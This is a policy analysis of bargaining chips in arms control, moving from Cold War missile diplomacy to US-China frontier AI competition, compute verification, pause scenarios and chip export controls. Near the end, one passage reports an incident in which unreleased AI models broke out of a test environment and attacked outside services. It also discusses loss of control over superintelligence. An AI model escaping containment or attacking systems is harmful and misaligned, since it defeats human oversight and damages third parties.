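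Soviet weapons files kept by Kataev and used in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* indicate, however, that SDI did not bring Moscow back to the talks, because internal Soviet assessments did not specifically consider the programme until about 1985, after both sides had agreed to resume. The first major Soviet response was to imitate it. In July 1985 Soviet leaders approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons, which the arms industry had assembled mostly from projects it already wanted to fund. One result was a mock-up of a laser spacecraft, which failed to reach orbit in May 1987.

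Soviet scientists meanwhile concluded that the United States was unlikely to have even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. After Reykjavik the military planned cheaper countermeasures, including decoys, faster-burning missiles and weapons to attack American satellites. The leadership approved these plans in the summer of 1987. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their forces without first stopping SDI. He found no sign that Moscow had ever considered trading its strategic missiles for limits on the programme. Moscow wanted the cuts anyway, but thought they would be unsafe if the United States was free to build defences.

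Podvig also finds no evidence that responding to SDI put measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. He writes that shifting resources to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. Gorbachev's warning of October 1986 is somewhat at odds with this. Fear of a future race may have pushed him towards concessions without this showing up in budgets or weapons plans. But Gorbachev stopped linking the missiles to SDI after he had become less afraid of the programme, which is hard to explain if fear of it produced the treaty.

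The evidence that SDI delayed agreement is stronger. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records Reagan's complaint that the Soviet package at Reykjavik was aimed at killing SDI and was a major step backward after earlier talk of a separate deal on medium-range missiles. Two days after the summit, Gorbachev was still telling the Politburo to accept "only the package", according to minutes published by the National Security Archive. He held to that position for another four and a half months. The dispute over missile defence also helped keep Reagan and Gorbachev from concluding a treaty on strategic weapons, which their governments did not sign until 1991.

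### What the success cost

The deployment decision did harm long before it brought any benefit. Burr notes that some people in Moscow saw it as the "last drop" and thought they had nothing left to lose by invading Afghanistan. Soviet troops entered the country less than two weeks after the ministers met.

The most dangerous period was the autumn of 1983, just before the first Pershing IIs arrived. NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow seriously expected an attack, but the Pershing IIs gave Soviet leaders a new reason to fear a surprise strike. Within weeks the two sides stopped negotiating about nuclear weapons, and they did not resume until March 1985.

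The Soviet Union could also have kept matching the deployment. In 1984 it moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and it worked to make the defences around Moscow able to intercept Pershing IIs. It also planned to modernise the SS-20. If Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, had lived longer or had a more conventional successor, both sides might have kept their missiles into the 1990s. Western governments could not have known in 1979 that within six years the Soviet Union would have a leader willing to scrap an entire class of weapons.

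### Fear, willingness and timing

The Pershing II met the first condition for a useful bargaining chip, which is that the rival fears the weapon. American specialists doubted that it had the range or accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack, but Soviet officials never believed them. As with Safeguard, the weapon was more useful in negotiations because the rival took it more seriously than its owner did. But while an interceptor can only shoot down what the other side launches, a missile that may reach its target within minutes gives the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis. The threat of a fast strike therefore strengthened the American bargaining position but also made the Pershing II more dangerous to keep.

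Reagan was much more willing to trade away the European missiles than SDI. In 1987 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads, and Reagan overruled him. Reagan had offered to give them all up in 1981, and NATO had accepted from the start that talks could change its plans. He had made no such offer on SDI, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

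Timing mattered less than it would have in a new race, because the Soviet Union had built first. Deploying missiles improved NATO's own position if talks failed, as well as worsening Moscow's, so NATO had less to lose by deploying than a state that introduces a weapon its rival lacks. The missiles also kept their bargaining value for four years because Moscow had no cheap way to cancel the threat. SDI, by contrast, lost much of its bargaining value before the United States had built anything, once Soviet engineers had worked out how to defeat it.

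The case also suggests that the rival's leader must be able to get a deal past his own side. Gorbachev managed this partly by keeping his senior marshal out of the room, and partly by luck. In May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Defence Minister Sokolov and other senior officers who opposed the treaty.

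## What changes when the asset is frontier AI

Reagan and Gorbachev could write numbers into a treaty because both sides could count missiles and confirm their destruction. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A developer's main assets are its chips, its researchers and its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. A rival therefore has trouble confirming that a developer has stopped work or given up a bargaining chip.

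### Nuclear arms and AI compared

American instruments detected Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad, and Western governments could see Gorbachev's troop cuts happening. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a tank division, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that inspectors have to look closely at a technology if its military and civilian uses look alike, and that a close look exposes other secrets if the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces.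 An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same framework to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, and are more hopeful. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. A more immediate difficulty is that companies sell general-purpose models. The training run for next year's product may also be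 a step towards superintelligence, and an observer could not tell the two apart, so Vaynman and Volpe's description fits better for now.

Civilian uses also make restraint a greater sacrifice. President Bush lost little when he scrapped artillery shells that his generals considered obsolete, but AI has far more riding on it commercially. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Amazon alone invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. A government that halts AI development may also delay new medicines and economic growth. Because a real pause would sacrifice so much, it would be a more informative signal but harder to sustain at home.

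A lead in AI may also last longer than a lead in weapons. The United States was about four years ahead with multiple warheads, but having them did not help it design better ones. AI systems help write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate this research fully by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, a group that tests AI systems, more than 99% of the tasks are automated by 2032. It is unclear whether partial automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest a faster trend since its recent Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speedup as of August 2026. If the gains compound, a small lead could grow into a large one, and a state that stopped first would give up more.

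Control of the asset also differs. In 1991 the president could order the Army and Navy to give up their warheads, but private companies own the leading American AI models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that a rival may not distinguish between these companies and the government. It cites a finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power. China may therefore treat any American company's progress as the US government's, but one company's pause doesn't show that the others have stopped.

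### Checking what the chips are doing

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute, because chips are physical and their number limits what a developer can do. The Institute for Progress describes several methods that would reveal how a data centre uses its chips without exposing the owner's secrets:

- Meters record the building's power draw and similar signals, from which analysts infer the type of work.
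- Secure hardware in the chips lets the owner prove particular facts about their use.
- Spot checks rerun a small sample of the computations to see whether they match what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system inspects confidential records, reports only whether the owner has broken the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

None of these methods is mature, and some optimistic estimates put the number of people working on them worldwide at barely 50. An agreement signed today would probably need intrusive inspections or the closure of whole data centres. Even perfect meters would cover only the data centres governments had declared. Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared ones using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. The Institute for Progress compares the research it wants to Project Vela, the American programme for verifying Soviet compliance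 with the 1963 test ban.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect any rules to bind the United States, where courts enforce them, while the Chinese government lets its own companies ignore them. This is a good reason to insist on verification. They also argue that effective verification is impossible because the models are proprietary, but this goes too far, since engineers are designing verification methods that would let owners keep their models secret. Nobody knows yet whether these methods would catch a determined cheat. The Institute for Progress proposes a competition with prizes for breaking mock agreements undetected, which would be a cheap way to find out.

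### Six possible moves

The table sorts six moves that a government or company could make by what a rival would see and what the mover could undo.

| Move | Can the rival see it? | Can the mover undo it? | Immediate effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Not reliably | Yes, quickly | Shrinks during the pause |
| Withhold a release | Yes, but not what the developer does with the model internally | Yes | Little or none |
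| Admit outside evaluators | Yes, if they can publish | Access can end, but they keep what they learned | Little or none |
| Ease chip exports | Yes, the chips arrive | Only for chips not yet shipped | Shrinks as the rival uses them |
| Tighten chip exports | Yes | Yes | Grows, after a delay |
| Add compute | The buildings, but not their use | Yes, at great expense | Grows |

A training pause meets several of Osgood's rules, because a developer can announce it in advance, keep it short and retain everything it has already built. But it breaks the rule that the rival should be able to check each step. It is also a weak signal. Developers stop between training runs anyway, so one planning to exploit its rival could announce such a gap as a pause. Gorbachev's test halt met the same suspicion, though instruments could confirm that he had stopped.

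Withholding a release is easier for a rival to see, but it could backfire. The Institute for Progress worries about a growing gap between the models companies use internally and those available to everyone else. A rival that shares this worry may conclude that the developer is keeping its best system for itself.

Outside evaluators fit Osgood's plan best, since they can publish what a system does and their visits give up little of the lead. But they have a weakness that Patell and Guest identify in all such checks. A rival needs to know both what the declared systems can do and that there are no undeclared ones, and evaluators invited by a company can help only with the first.

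Easing chip exports is the most convincing of the six as a signal, because a state that planned to exploit its rival would not want to strengthen it. But it breaks Osgood's rule about keeping enough in reserve. If the rival doesn't reciprocate a pause, the developer can end it at once and lose only some weeks, whereas a rival that has received chips can train with them for years. The rival may also attribute the sale to the profits chipmakers earn, much as Western officials attributed some of Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet poverty.

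Tighter export controls come closest to a good bargaining chip. They hurt the rival more than they help the government that imposes them, and that government can lift them without giving up any system of its own. But they lose value as the rival learns to make its own chips, so the government has to be willing to trade them while they still matter. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to keep its control over chips and chipmaking tools and to deny China as much as possible. If that view prevails, the controls won't serve as a bargaining chip.

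New compute frightens a rival too, but its owner will rarely give it up because, as with the cruise missile, people keep finding new uses for it after someone has proposed trading it away. A government could more plausibly offer to limit what its data centres do, which again requires verification.

### What an unanswered pause costs

An example shows when a developer can stop first and still be ahead. Suppose it has a six-month lead, measured in months of progress at today's speed. If it pauses completely and takes two months to notice that its rival has not followed, its lead falls to four months. The other rows of the table change the starting lead or assume that AI has doubled the speed of research.

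| Starting lead | Speed of research | Position after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Today's | 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | Doubled | 2 months ahead |
| 1 month | Today's | 1 month behind |
| 1 month | Doubled | 3 months behind |

At the current pace of AI development, a developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after two unanswered pauses and level with its rival after a third. If it kept pausing for nineteen months without a response, as Gorbachev did with his test halt, it would end up more than a year behind.

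Smaller steps use up less of the developer's lead. If progress is proportional to compute, moving a quarter of the research chips to other work for two months would set the developer back about half a month. The Institute for Progress proposes something similar, in which companies that cross a danger threshold would shift resources from automated research to safety work and new applications. Better verification can also substitute for a longer lead. If the developer could notice within two weeks that its rival had not followed, it would still be ahead after the attempt, even if it had started with a lead of only one month.

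The illustration leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. If the leader's better AI lets it work one and a half times as fast as its rival, its lead would have grown from six months to seven without the two-month pause, so pausing leaves the lead three months shorter than it would have been. But if the rival learns partly by copying the leader's released models, it will slow down once the leader stops releasing them.

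The size of any American lead over China is the least certain factor. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in 2025, expected major powers to reach important milestones at close to the same time, and saw the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of convergence. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026, put China behind in both leading models and the hardware to run them. Patell and Guest see only "some chance" that the United States will get powerful AI significantly earlier. These are judgements, and each side may have better systems than the ones it has released. Rendall and colleagues call assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and frequently wrong. They also cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

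The gap in ability that a lead of a given number of months represents also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the figure the Institute for Progress uses, a developer with a six-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to what the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, the same lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long.

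### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a different sense. They ask how the United States could build very powerful AI and still convince rivals that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. They fear that a rival might otherwise attack first to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all other states indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival's belief in it may be enough to cause a war.

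They sort the costs that might make such a promise believable by when the state pays and whether keeping its word changes the bill:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | None | The upkeep of a foreign base |
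| Reducible | Now | It gets some or all of the payment back | Assets held by a third party |

In their model, neither sunk costs nor installment costs can show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state will copy any payment that a restrained one is willing to make. Suppose that war would cost either state 10, and that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 60 because peace also gives it the chance to dominate.

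Kydd's theory of reassurance leads to a similar result. At 30% trust, a step deters exploiters only if it is worth at least 60% of the later stakes. When those stakes are world dominance, no government could sacrifice that much.

Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, which is 50 in this example. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial for a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which intentions change. An election can replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, and the prospect of dominance may change the intentions of the president already in office.

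They find reducible costs more promising because these give a state a material reason to keep its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be valuable enough to matter to a state on the verge of dominance, and that state might also be able to take them back by force.

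The strongest promises in the paper are foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act impossible. Developers might remove dangerous abilities from their models or train them to refuse orders to attack another state's sovereignty, but they cannot yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also have to check that no secret system lacked the guarantee, that a system with the guarantee had not helped design a successor without it, and that scientific discoveries made by the system had not led to new weapons.

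Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure of the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 50% chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 15%. If Beijing considers war a tenth as bad as that outcome, it has reason to attack when the risk exceeds 10%. Lowering the last estimate to 30% cuts the risk to 9%, so Washington wouldn't have to remove all doubt. Even that may be difficult. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words.

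A pause in building avoids the power-shift problem because a state that pauses is not yet strong enough to break its word without consequences. This is a reason to seek restraint before anyone has a decisive system, even though verification is immature.

### Assurance or deadlock?

Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this situation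 a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

One paper gives each state 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The paper therefore argues that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples leads to the opposite conclusion. An American government close to building superintelligence sees a 10% risk of losing control of it, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. The government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds, even though it thinks China is 80% likely to hold back. The example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, which they think should change the answer. But comparing the two sets of numbers shows how much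 the decision depends on the danger a government sees in its own project.

Another example shows how that estimate can change the game. Joint restraint is worth 0 points, winning the race 10, losing it −10 and a loss of human control −100. The government in the table is ahead and thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a race. For simplicity, the risk of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both do.

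| Outcome for the leading government | It sees a 5% risk of losing control | It sees a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It builds while the rival restrains | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Joint restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Joint buildup | 2.6 | −8.2 |
| It restrains while the rival builds | −14.5 | −23.5 |

The leader has assurance preferences when it sees a 15% risk and is in deadlock when it sees a 5% risk, although its values are the same in both columns. An evenly matched government that saw a 5% risk would score −5 for a joint buildup, so its game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The leader stays in deadlock only while it thinks its chance of winning is above about 76%.

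Building frontier AI to gain leverage makes little sense for a government that thinks it is very dangerous. In the bargaining model used for Safeguard, the builder gained because failed talks would hurt only its rival. If racing endangers both sides equally, each gets 0 if talks fail. They still split the benefits of a deal equally, but the builder ends up with 4 instead of 5 because it has paid for the race. The rival may also doubt that the builder would carry out a threat that endangers itself.

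If the leader sees little danger, the rival gains nothing by stopping first. To get the leader to agree to joint restraint, the rival has to lower the leader's expected chance of winning or convince the leader that the danger is greater than it thinks. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead to give Washington more time and leverage. A longer lead might make Beijing keener to negotiate, but it also raises Washington's expected chance of winning, which makes joint restraint less attractive to Washington if it sees little danger.

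A country that expects to lose an AI race has a good reason to prefer honest joint restraint to an open race. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. But on the numbers above, a follower with a 10% chance of winning that sees a 5% risk scores −12.6 in a joint buildup and 0 under joint restraint. Cheating would still be its first choice, so its game is a prisoner's dilemma, and verification could make a deal possible. The policy Dodge and Hochberg recommend for the United States, which is to go "as quickly as possible", is a clearer case of deadlock.

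Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race. They see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Their case is strong if the danger is real, but a shared interest helps only if both governments recognise it. They acknowledge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want, and that policymakers are likely to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

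Researchers disagree about the danger too. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More concrete evidence comes from recent incidents such as one in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. If outside evaluators can investigate such incidents and publish their findings, governments on both sides can revise their estimates of the danger. Evaluators could therefore help turn deadlock into an assurance game, which neither a pause nor an export control does directly.

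Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing safety research, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Can a lead buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence, though he accepted that it could be dangerous. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" parts of that lead by spending extra time on safety at the critical moment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He has a point, because a developer with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety and stay ahead, which it could not do in a close race.

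Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China refrains from attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepts American terms or loses a confrontation without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use the lead for safety work. A further problem follows from Katzke and Futerman's argument about war. A rival that expects to win the race has less reason to attack, but it will expect to win only if the race is close. A lead large enough to leave time for safety work is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack.

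Aschenbrenner expected the leading side to use its lead during an "intelligence explosion", when AI would be rapidly improving itself. A lead of six months at today's pace would then last less than six months. If research ran twice as fast on both sides, the rival would do the same work in three months, and if it ran ten times as fast, in about 18 days. Safety work might speed up too, but probably by less if it depended on people checking the results.

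The decision to pause might also rest with a company, even though the lead would be the country's. If two American companies were a month apart and China were six months behind them, the leading company could not pause for even three months without falling behind its American competitor, unless both paused together.

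## Chips and export controls in the US-China AI talks

The American government can slow every AI developer in China by stopping the sale of the chips they need, while a company that pauses slows only itself. Washington has tightened and loosened its export controls several times since 2022, and has traded some of them for minerals and other trade concessions. Neither government has reported an American offer to lift controls in return for limits on Chinese AI, the trade that the bargaining-chip strategy calls for.

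### From the first controls to a truce

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it planned to refuse most applications. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A government with that aim has no reason to trade away its lead, so the administration probably meant the controls to stay. In 2023 it tightened them to cover chips that the American company Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market.

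China also had leverage. In December 2024, after Biden widened the controls again, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to American estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

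The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. The restriction had become a bargaining chip, but Washington traded it for magnets rather than concessions on AI. Within weeks, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

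On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded ten days later by announcing a licensing system for rare earths, magnets and related know-how, which Heidi Crebo-Rediker calls "very extreme" in CFR's *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year, which put them roughly back where they had been in early September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also lists Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients and on ending retaliation against American chipmakers, but none of these terms limits AI.

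In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, as measured under American export rules. This was a poor initiative by Osgood's rules, because Trump did not publicly ask Beijing for anything in return and the fee gave him an obvious selfish motive.

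### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 for the first of four meetings with Xi planned for the year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments' accounts differed on details. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the American fact sheet mentioned rare earths while China's main readout did not name them. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, technology received only light discussion, and neither side's readout explicitly addressed the competition over it.

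Four days after Trump left, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held one such meeting before, in Geneva in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from each side's delegations that Washington treats these talks as a way to manage specific risks, while Beijing treats them more as a pillar of the whole relationship, as climate talks once were. If so, Beijing may value the meetings even when they achieve little on AI.

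When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), China's readout said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both governments confirmed the channel, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs.

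Xi seemed to favor restrictions more than Trump did. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Because China is behind in AI, we can infer little from Xi's position about whether China would comply with restrictions.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to The Straits Times, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would have come from renting and another 7% from smuggled chips.

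On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of US AI chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. This is a little over a third of the 2,048 chips of similar speed that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers on this scale.

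The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day.

Domestic politics explains the rule's timing better than the idea that Washington wanted a new bargaining chip for the meeting. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had strengthened officials who wanted tighter controls. The Commerce Department's export control bureau stressed in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads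 this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. It could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when other parts of the trade truce expire.

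| Date | Move | Offered as a step to match? | Held for trade? | Asked in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and tools | No | Probably not | Nothing |
| Jul 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume | No | Yes | Rare-earth magnets |
| Oct 2025 | Both suspend recent trade restrictions | No, negotiated jointly | Yes, by both | The other's suspension and further trade concessions |
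| Dec 2025 | US agrees to H200 sales | No | Not openly | A quarter of the revenue, but nothing from Beijing |
| Sep 2026 | Both accept an AI incident channel | No, negotiated jointly | No | The same from the other side |
| Nov 2026 | US restricts rented computing | No | No sign of it | Nothing |
| Nov 2026 | China extends its pause on the minerals ban | Partly | Yes | No new demand, but a warning against further curbs |

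China's extension comes closest to Osgood's plan. Beijing believed the other side had broken a promise but kept its own, while saying it could still retaliate. A generous tit for tat player behaves similarly when it overlooks an occasional breach. But the extension lasts only about six weeks and continues a bargain both sides had already made. Xi also has domestic reasons for patience, since he faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

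### Which controls are for sale?

Trump is willing to use many things as bargaining chips. The Heritage Foundation (2026) quotes him calling arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September the White House was still reviewing a package worth more than $14 billion. His record on the H20 and the corporate blacklist suggests he would trade chip controls too.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, seems to want the main controls to stay. He told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Officials also explained the November rule as a way to protect a technology from adversaries. Nobody in the administration has said what China could do to have the rule lifted.

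Lutnick favours selling more chips to China, and Prokerala's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* cites a New York Times report that the dispute extends beyond him and Bessent. Trump has endorsed parts of both views. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

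These divisions weaken the controls as bargaining chips. Kissinger feared that intransigence and flexibility would each ruin Safeguard's value, and Beijing can find evidence of both. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Chinese leaders have no reason to offer anything for the controls if they think they are permanent, and they can cultivate Trump and wait if they think that one faction imposed the controls and that he may overrule it.

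In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame divisions in the administration for the latest curbs, which gives them a reason to protect the relationship with Trump himself. This strategy has limits, because the Treasury and State Department helped draft the November rule, and Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen while he called Xi his friend.

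### What Chinese orders show

Chinese orders give some idea of how much Beijing would concede to have the controls lifted. The H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been "a paucity of orders". He thought Chinese buyers were holding back to build up their own chip industry, which he judged "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

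If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that has cut it off before. Permission to buy H200s is then worth little in negotiations, even though they are better than Chinese chips. Demand may also be weak for other reasons. Some companies could rent better chips abroad until November, and buyers may not want to build a data centre around a chip that Washington could restrict again. Bessent also has an interest in saying both that China needs American chips and that selling it a few older ones does no harm.

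China responded to the November rule by protesting strongly over rented computing, which shows that it values some kinds of access more than others. Figures from the Institute for Progress suggest why. Suppose China would have had 100 units of advanced compute at the end of 2027, with 33 rented abroad, 7 smuggled and 60 from other sources, mostly domestic chips and legal imports. A perfectly enforced rule on renting would leave 67, so lifting it would raise China's compute by about half and would be worth a substantial concession.

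The value would not last. If growth in domestic production doubled the 60 units to 120, lifting the same rule would add 33 units to 127, an increase of only about a quarter. Enforcement will also be leaky in practice, which lowers the value from the start. The controls on chipmaking tools probably hold their value longest, because they slow the domestic production that would make the other controls irrelevant. American hawks would also be least willing to trade these controls.

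### The case for trading controls only within a deal

Advocates of leverage argue that a government that expects to lose a race has a reason to accept limits on it. They conclude that Washington should preserve its advantage in chips and loosen controls only as part of an agreement that also limits China. On this view, the H200 decision was a mistake because Trump gave up something China might have made concessions for, and got only a share of Nvidia's sales in return.

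There is good evidence that Beijing cares about the controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) says that Chinese leaders used the May summit partly to forestall new tariffs and export controls. Garcia Herrero calls it "very important for China" to stop the spiral of new controls, and thinks Xi's team needs to negotiate "night and day" with friendly American officials before the leaders meet again. This urgency suggests that China has a use for American technology.

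But China can retaliate against American pressure. Its mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, and Brian Wong of Hong Kong University lists regulatory reviews and restrictions on American companies' market access as other options. In the bargaining model used for Safeguard, the rival matches the weapon and both sides end up worse off. Washington could still gain if its controls hurt China more than Chinese controls hurt the United States, but the 2025 truce suggests that both sides suffered serious damage.

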